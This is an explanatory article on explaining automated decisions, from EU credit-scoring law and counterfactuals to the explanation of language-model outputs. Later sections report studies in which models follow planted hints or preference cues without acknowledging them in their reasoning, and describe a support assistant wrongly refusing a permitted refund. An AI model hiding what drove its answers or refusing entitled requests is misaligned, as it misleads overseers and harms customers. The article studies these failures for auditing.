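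The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found CK not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how the agency had reached that result, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent CK a score that contradicted the assessment by indicating very good credit standing. The agency argued that trade secrecy protected everything else.

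In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the agency hadn't explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the agency had already complied, although it had disclosed nothing more. CK went back to court, where an expert proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed giving CK a list of scores from the six months before and after the assessment, so that CK could check that the agency had used the same calculation for other people.

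The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the system's complexity does not excuse failing to provide one. If the real assessment differed from the score CK received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

The Court reasoned that giving someone the algorithm isn't enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible. For example, the refused loan applicant's formula, *Score = 700 − 10U − 20M − 5UM + 2Y*, contains everything needed to calculate the score, but most people couldn't tell from it which part of their record had mattered. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding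 the reasons.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like this, a national court could accept a simpler explanation: a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The judgment doesn't require every company to provide such counterfactuals or guarantee that one will be enough in every case.

Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. Even if CK never sees the formula, an independent body could compare it with the agency's explanation.

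The case also shows how the information needed to explain a decision can be split between companies. Dun & Bradstreet calculated the score, but the phone operator refused CK a contract. Dun & Bradstreet may not have known what score the operator required, and the operator may not have known what lowered CK's score. A firm that buys scores should therefore make sure its contract with the supplier gives it access to the reasons for them.

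### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, text consolidated as of 27 July 2026).

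Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a decision by a loan officer who uses a score as one consideration among several. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 won't apply where the GDPR right does.

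Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the start date that the Austrian social ministry gave in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, but it did not change Article 86 or its start date.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act probably has little practical effect yet. It depends on a system being high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the classification rules for the listed systems don't apply until 2 December 2027. Even after that date, the Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The conclusion about Article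 86 is inferred from these dates, because the amendment doesn't address the article directly, and a court could disagree. For now, someone refused a loan by an automated system in the EU should rely on the GDPR.

Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, points out that the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The list excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the hotel guest whose card payment failed won't have a claim under Article 86 even after 2027. The GDPR might not help either, because blocking one purchase of headphones may not have a significant enough effect.

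BEUC wants official guidelines that apply the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard to Article 86. It argues that an explanation should help people recognise possible breaches of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight. No court has yet adopted this reading. If one does, feature attributions alone will be far from enough, because they contain no information about who checked the decision.

### Rules and people outside the model

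A refusal can come from a part of the process that the model's explanation doesn't cover. The US commentary deals with several such cases:

| What stopped the application | What the stated reasons must cover |
|---|---|
| A score below the pass mark | Factors in the score |
| An automatic rule, such as one against recent bankrupts | The specific factor in the rule |
| A loan officer, after the applicant passed the scoring | What the officer reviewed |
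| A loan officer, after a middling score | Factors from both the score and the review |

Suppose an applicant scores 650, which is a pass, but the lender refuses them because they were bankrupt in the past two years. The model's attributions explain the passing score, so if the software puts the two lowest ones in the refusal letter, it will cite factors that had nothing to do with the refusal. The software should first identify the step that ended the application and then take the reasons from that step.

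A loan officer who overrides the model should record why at the time of the decision. If an officer refuses an applicant with a passing score and leaves the reason field blank, and the system fills it with attributions, the letter will present the attributions as the officer's reasons. If an officer approves someone the model would have refused, a later reviewer who sees only the attributions will be unable to tell why that applicant got a loan and another with the same score didn't.

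Changes to the pass mark are easy to overlook. Suppose the lender has less money to lend and raises the mark from 620 to 640. An applicant who scores 630 now fails but would have passed the week before. If the baseline hasn't changed, their attributions are the same in both weeks, so a list of factors can't show what changed. Regulation B still requires the lender to give factor-based reasons, and "you scored too low" isn't enough. But the lender can add a sentence about the higher pass mark, so the applicant doesn't search their credit record for a recent problem that doesn't exist.

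### What would have had to differ

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) made the best-known case for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result next time. A counterfactual can do this in one sentence, even if the reader doesn't understand the model and the company doesn't reveal it.

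In the credit example, the counterfactuals follow directly from the formula. With two missed payments and three years of history, the score depends only on utilisation, U, in tens of percent:

700 − 10U − 40 − 10U + 6 = 666 − 20U

This reaches 620 when U is 2.3, so the applicant would have passed with utilisation of 23% or less. If utilisation stays at 80% and the number of missed payments, M, varies instead, the score is:

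700 − 80 − 20M − 40M + 6 = 626 − 60M

With no missed payments, the score is 626, which is a pass. With one, it is 566, which isn't. The same method gives two further counterfactuals. The sums of money below assume a balance of $8,000 and a credit limit of $10,000:

| Change | New score | Can the applicant do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of 23% | 620 | Yes, by repaying $5,700 |
| No missed payments | 626 | Only if both entries are wrong or expire |
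| One missed payment and utilisation of 44% | 620 | By repaying $3,600, once one entry has gone |
| 60 years of credit history | 620 | No |

The lender has to decide which of these to show. Wachter and colleagues propose an automatic search for the altered case $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+\sum_j\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's output, $y'$ is the desired output and $x_j$ is the applicant's value for feature $j$. The search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much a feature typically varies among people. Dividing by it lets the software compare changes in features with different units.

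A change can be small in statistical distance but hard for the applicant to make. Suppose the MAD is 20 percentage points for utilisation and 1 for missed payments. Cutting utilisation from 80% to 23% is then a distance of 57 ÷ 20, or 2.85, while removing two missed payments is a distance of 2. The search would return the second change because its distance is smaller, although the applicant can't go back and make those payments on time.

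The lender could leave out features that people can't change, but some applicants need that information. If both missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, the applicant should know that correcting the record would be enough to pass. If only one is wrong, correcting it won't be enough. The letter could therefore give two counterfactuals, one for applicants who think the record is wrong and one for those who accept it.

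Even a change within the applicant's control may be too expensive, since someone who needs a loan may not have $5,700 to spare. Borrowing the money elsewhere would lower their card utilisation but leave their total debt the same. This would be enough for the example model, but might not be for a model that also counted other loans. The other way to reach 23% is a credit limit of nearly $35,000, which few lenders would give to someone with this record.

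The change may also not work later, because the lender may have a new model or pass mark by the time the applicant has repaid the money. The lender should say whether it will honour the figure and for how long. It might reasonably hesitate to commit, since people with low utilisation in the training data may have repaid their loans because they had stable finances, and someone who clears a balance just to pass may be no safer than before. A lender that won't honour a counterfactual can still tell the applicant that they would have passed, but it shouldn't present this as advice on how to pass next time.

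### When the lender chooses the explanation

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations computed after a decision don't meet the aims of transparency law. In their view, most legal demands for explanations involve parties with conflicting interests. For example, a refused loan applicant wants grounds to challenge a decision that the lender wants to be final. The lender also chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. For a complex model, many explanations are defensible, so the lender can pick the one that suits it, and the applicant has no correct answer to compare it with.

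The credit example supports them. The lender can truthfully blame either utilisation or missed payments, and if it sells debt consolidation loans, it might prefer to blame utilisation. It also has several true counterfactuals to choose from. The *Dun & Bradstreet* case went beyond selective reporting. The agency sent CK a score that contradicted the assessment used against CK, and the enforcing authority accepted that the agency had done its duty.

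One reply is that the lender can choose its method and comparison group in advance, as recommended earlier, and give both to its regulator. The lender could still choose ones that suit it on average, so the regulator should ask how the principal reasons would change with other methods and comparison groups.

Counterfactuals have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can check them, for example by running it to see whether an applicant with utilisation of 23% scores 620. There is no equally direct test for whether missed payments were the "main" reason, since that depends on what the applicant is compared with. But a true counterfactual can still leave out something important. If changing an applicant's sex would also have changed the decision, a letter that mentions only utilisation conceals discrimination even though it is accurate.

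Using a readable model, as Rudin recommends, does not settle which reason is the main one. The example formula is fully readable, yet the main reason for its output still changes with the comparison group. This ambiguity comes partly from asking for the main reason, whatever the model. The advantage of a readable model is that outsiders can check all the claims about it themselves.

Bordt and colleagues are right that an applicant shouldn't have to rely on an explanation that only the lender can check. That is a strong argument for independent access to models, and the Court's procedure for trade secrets provides some in individual disputes. It is a weaker argument for abolishing explanations, because they show applicants where to start looking for errors. An applicant who receives the letter above can check their credit record for the two missed payments and may find that the record is wrong.

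### When an accurate explanation supports a decision

Suppose the lender's explanation is accurate and missed payments really did cost the applicant 115 points. Whether the refusal was justified depends on further questions that the attribution can't answer:

| Question | How this refusal could fail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What lowered the score? | The letter blames the wrong factor | Tests of the explanation |
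| Is that factor a legitimate ground? | Missed payments don't predict default on this kind of loan | Repayment records, results for different groups, the law |
| Did the lender apply its rule properly? | The missed payments belong to somebody else, or the software used another product's pass mark | Source records, decision log |

The lender can explain a score accurately, and base it on something sensible like missed payments, but still make the wrong decision. If the pass mark for this product was really 500, the applicant should have got the loan with 506 points.

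US law treats disclosing a factor and justifying its use as separate matters. The rule about the age of an applicant's car requires the lender to disclose a factor even when its relevance isn't obvious. Rules against discrimination cover some illegitimate factors, and an honest list of reasons helps people enforce those rules. The lender also can't replace an embarrassing reason with a better one. Suppose a model refuses someone because of a faulty feature, and staff later discover a recent bankruptcy that would have justified refusal anyway. A letter that gave the bankruptcy as the reason would still be false, because the decision wasn't based on it.

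The explanation of a decision is closest to its justification when the lender applies a simple rule that it chose deliberately. If its policy is to refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year, citing the rule both explains a refusal and gives the lender's argument for it. Nobody has to reconstruct the reason, though the lender still has to defend the policy and get the facts right.

A learned model is different because nobody at the lender decided that missed payments should count for more when utilisation is high. Training produced that interaction term because it fitted past data. The lender can defend the term with repayment data showing that applicants with both problems defaulted more often than the separate effects would predict. The attribution shows only that the term mattered in this case.

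The same standard should apply to models and human loan officers, because an officer's inability to reliably explain a decision doesn't make that decision justified. The standard may seem too demanding, since officers also act on habits and impressions that they never chose, and their stated reasons may be rationalisations. Models do have the advantage that their explanations are easier to test, since nobody can rerun an officer's judgement with one fact changed.

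Another objection is that a lender needs only to show that its model predicts well. If 15% of people who score around 506 default, compared with 4% of those around 620, a pass mark that excludes the first group may be sound business policy. But those figures don't establish that the lender has the right facts about a particular applicant, or that it may use every factor behind the prediction. A factor that closely tracks ethnicity could improve the model's predictions and still be unlawful or unfair to use.

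An accurate explanation can therefore serve as one premise in a justification. It identifies the lender's reason for the decision. The lender must then show that this reason is legitimate and that it applied the rule correctly to accurate information. If the lender can do this, the explanation is useful to both sides, because the applicant can see exactly which claims to challenge.

Some decisions will pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the applicant missed both payments because their bank's payment system failed. The entries are accurate, missed payments are a legitimate factor in general, and the lender applied its rule correctly. But these two missed payments don't help predict whether the applicant will repay a loan. No explanation of the model would reveal this, because the model never received the cause of the missed payments. The GDPR gives people subject to most permitted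 automated decisions the right to express their view and have a human intervene. These rights help only if the reviewer has the power to change the result. Here, the reviewer should ask for proof of the bank's failure and rescore the application without the two entries. The new score would be 626, and the applicant would get the loan.

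## Explaining the outputs of language models in products

Unlike a credit model, which turns a fixed list of features into one number, a language model takes in text and generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most products also connect it to searches, databases and other software. Suppose a shop's support assistant refuses to refund £180 headphones and cites the returns policy. The customer wants to know why, and so do the staff who must decide whether the refusal was a mistake.

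Feature attribution is poorly suited to this question. The assistant's input might be 6,000 tokens long, including the shop's instructions, some policy passages, the order record and the conversation. For an 80-token refusal, attributing every output token to every input token gives 480,000 numbers. Each output token also depends on the ones before it. Once the answer begins "Unfortunately", a refusal is almost certain, so an attribution for the word "can't" would give most of the weight to "Unfortunately". Explaining the probability of the whole answer avoids this but doesn't separate the decision to refuse from the choice of wording.

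Several model calls may contribute to one answer, and attributions for the last call can't show that an earlier search missed the right document. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched the web, it ran about three searches per request on average and got back 43 results. In research products, one model may plan the work, others gather sources and write notes, and another writes the report. To trace mistakes, annotators for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compare a sentence in the report with the plan, the notes and a list of verified sources. Each note numbers its references separately, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in the next.

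Products can offer other kinds of explanation instead:

| Explanation | Extra computation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | A few tokens per sentence | Read the source, then alter the passages and see whether the citation moves |
| Reasoning text | Often thousands of tokens, unless the model writes them anyway | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Explanation on request | One more answer | Change the stated reason and run the case again |
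| Removing passages | About 32 times the original answer | Predict the effect of removals not yet tried |
| Internal features | Very little for a simple classifier | Suppress a feature and see whether the answer changes |

### Does the source support the sentence?

To produce citations, a product typically retrieves some passages, numbers them, puts them in the prompt and instructs the model to mark each sentence with the number of its source passage. A reader will assume that the passage supports the sentence and that the model got the sentence from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) separates these two claims. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training can write "Berlin" and then cite any document that supports it, so the citation is correct even though the document played no part in the answer.

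Amani and colleagues published the newest figures on how often citations support claims in September 2026. They split answers into individual claims and used language models to check each one against the web pages. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, although other pages cited in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. For another 15–20% or more, they found no support in any of the pages. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation.

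In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that wrote research reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39–77% of cases. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing longer searches, this share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring is strict, since it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage and counts uncertain cases as failures. That may lower all the figures, but it's unlikely to explain such a steep fall.

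Other tests give quite different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of PhD-level research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on another benchmark, drawn from real use of the AI search engine Perplexity. The questions and scoring rules differ too much for any of these figures to predict how well a shop's assistant will handle a few dozen pages of policy. The shop should check a sample of its assistant's past answers by hand.

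Software can also check answers before customers see them. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a system whose first stage takes about 12 milliseconds to decide whether a request needs fact-checking. Slower models then look for errors only in the answers to requests that need it. But an accurate citation can still leave out something important. A returns policy may contain the sentence that the assistant cites, but make an exception for faulty goods in the next section.

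### Did the model use the source?

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether citations follow the wording of a passage instead of its meaning:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of those sentences and add them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
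3. They run the model again and check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article was still in the prompt.

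Citations moved for 9–15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The added words caused the moves, because without them the prompt is identical to the original and the citation stays where it was. Three search agents trained from the same model did no better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. Their training rewarded correct answers but not citing the right passage.

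These models had only 7 billion parameters, so the rate for a current commercial assistant could be much lower. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model instructed to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the altered passage, since it does contain the words. The test shows that a citation can depend on a few matching words, but it doesn't show which passage the answer itself depended on.

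### Removing passages from the context

Removing parts of the input is a more direct way to find out what an answer depends on. *ContextCite* (2024) removes different selections of sentences from the context and measures how likely the model is to produce its original statement each time. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does, and uses the weights as the attributions.

This takes 32 times as much computation as the original answer. If the shop used it for every answer, its computing bill would be 33 times as high, but using it only for the 1% of answers that customers dispute would raise the bill by about a third.

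The method works poorly when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the rule against returning opened headphones appears in both the policy and a help page. The assistant refuses 90% of the time if it sees either or both, and 10% of the time if it sees neither. In a simplified version that fits these probabilities directly, the best weighted sum starts at 30% and adds 40 points for each passage. It predicts that removing only the help page would cut refusals by 40 points, when the rate would stay at 90%. It also predicts a refusal rate of 110% with both passages present. Testing the weighted sum on a few removals that it wasn't fitted to, as the *ContextCite* paper suggests, would expose the problem.

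Another error occurs when one statement follows from an earlier one. If the assistant writes "You have opened the headphones" and then "so we can't refund them", the second sentence can rely on the first. Removing the order record may then hardly affect the second sentence, although the whole refusal depends on that record. A passage can also get no credit because the model learned the same fact in training. That result is correct, since the model didn't need the passage, but it would surprise a customer who had read the citation.

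### Reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Some products display this text and others show a summary. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries are about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and can omit its substance.

Even a model's full reasoning text may leave out what decided the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. Young kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

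The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
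| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Another scoring method put the overall rate at 83%, so the exact figures depend on the method used. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues had used the same six kinds of hint and found much lower rates: 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 75% for DeepSeek-R1 in Young's study. Young used more explicit hints and looser scoring, so the difference doesn't show that reasoning text has become more faithful.

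For customers, the bigger gap is between the model's reasoning and the answer they see. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In a product, the information that influences a model's output often comes from a database or document instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about someone's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or as a tool result. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and notes. All 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the information came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference from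 raw material. Across all cases, models followed a preference without recording it 3 to 21 percentage points more often when it came from a tool than when it came from the user's message.

Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning covered the preferences in the user's message less completely. A shop therefore can't assume that adding this instruction to the prompt will fix the problem.

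Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can omit a hint and still describe part of what the model did. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the reasoning had influenced those answers. With 16 attempts per question, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but extra attempts barely raised the chance of mentioning hints in hidden data.

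An omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But the customer gets only one answer, and if it leaves out the deciding factor, a mention in another attempt doesn't help them. It is also unclear whether mentioning a factor is good evidence that it influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared mentions of a cue with a measurement of its effect inside the model, but had only 30 usable cases, too few to determine whether the two are related.

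A model's reasoning can also be too general to explain a particular outcome. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning texts for the opposite answers were still 96% as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer, although GPT-4o's reasoning changed. If a support assistant behaved this way, it could give nearly the same reasons for granting a refund as for refusing one.

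### Asking the model afterwards

When a customer asks an assistant, "Why did you refuse?", the product calls the model again, and the model generates a plausible reply from the conversation. Nothing in this process checks the reply against the computation that produced the refusal. If the product has discarded the earlier reasoning or changed models, the new call has even less information about what caused the refusal.

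Asking a model for more detail doesn't necessarily help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but a measure of how much the steps mattered to the answer barely changed, from 14.1% to 15.4%.

Staff can test some of these explanations. If the assistant replies that it refused because the customer had opened the headphones, staff can change "opened" to "unopened" in a copy of the case and run it again. If the assistant still refuses, the explanation was at best incomplete. Staff should run this test before they rely on the explanation in a dispute.

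### Reading the model's internal features

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to concepts people recognise. Both have been used in live products to classify messages.

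*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes use activations that Gemini computes anyway, so they add very little computation. The best probes performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts with uncertain scores to a language model reduced errors further. A probe's score indicates whether a prompt looks harmful, but it doesn't explain Gemini's reply.

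The Japanese technology company Rakuten uses a small model's internal features to find and filter out personal data, such as names and phone numbers, in messages to its AI agents. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by Goodfire, which helped build the system, reports that a classifier using sparse autoencoder features scored 96% on a measure combining missed and false detections. The small model itself scored 51% when asked to find the data. It runs alongside the model answering the user, so its features can't explain the agent's answer.

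One company, Guide Labs, does aim to explain outputs to users. Its *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced a platform built on Steerling-8B, a model the company designed to be interpretable. The platform is meant to show users which concepts drove an output, but so far it is a research preview, open by invitation. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* also describes tracing generated text to the closest training documents. As with the similar payments in the fraud example, the closest documents aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the output. To test a concept, a developer could suppress it and see whether the output changes.

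### The refused refund

The shop can learn more from its own records than from the assistant's account. Suppose the customer had written that one side of the headphones was dead, and the assistant replied that the shop doesn't refund opened audio products, citing section 4 of the policy. With made-up details, the record might contain:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Retrieved text | The prompt included section 4, on opened goods, but not section 5, which allows refunds for faulty ones |
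| Tool calls | The assistant searched for "opened headphones return". It also looked up the order, which had a staff note reading "third refund request this year" |
| Prompt version | Version 31, introduced last week, tells the assistant to refuse when the policy is unclear. Version 30 told it to ask a colleague |
| Rules outside the model | Refunds over £150 need staff approval, but this rule never ran because the assistant had already refused |
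| Model version and settings | Which model to use when running the case again |

Staff can already see that the citation is genuine, that the refusal contradicted the shop's policy, and that the search missed the relevant section. Saving the prompt version is worthwhile because instructions can change a model's behaviour considerably. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for a different model, it searched the web for 478 of 1,000 requests instead of 634.

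The assistant's own account couldn't have established most of this. It never received section 5, so it couldn't report that the section was missing. It also wouldn't know that the prompt had changed last week or that another rule might have blocked the refund later. It could deny that the staff note had affected the decision, but that denial would be weak evidence because the note came from a tool and its meaning was only implied. Gema and colleagues found that influences are least likely to appear in a model's reasoning under those conditions.

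The record has limits too. It shows what went into and came out of each step, but not how the model used it. If an outside company runs the search, the shop will see the results but not why they ranked where they did. To find out what affected the refusal, staff can run altered copies of the case. Because a model's answers can vary, they should run each version several times:

| Version of the case | Refusals in 20 runs |
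|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 |
| Without the staff note | 19 |
| Without section 4 | 17 |
| With section 5 added | 2 |

Adding the missing section nearly always reversed the decision, so the failed search explains the refusal better than anything the assistant wrote. The note made little or no difference, although 20 runs could miss a small effect. Removing section 4 also had little effect, perhaps because version 31 of the prompt includes an instruction to refuse when the policy is unclear. The rule the assistant cited was real, but the refusal barely depended on it. Staff should run these tests soon after a complaint, since the model's supplier may withdraw that version of the model.

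For decisions as simple as this one, the shop could have ordinary code decide instead of the language model. The model would only read the customer's message and fill in a short form with the delivery date, whether the product is open and whether it is faulty. The code would then apply the returns policy, and a template would state the rule it applied. The customer would therefore see the actual reason for the decision, although the shop would still have to defend the rule itself, as a lender does. The model could still misread "one side is dead" and record the headphones as working, so the reply should list the facts on the form and let the customer correct them.
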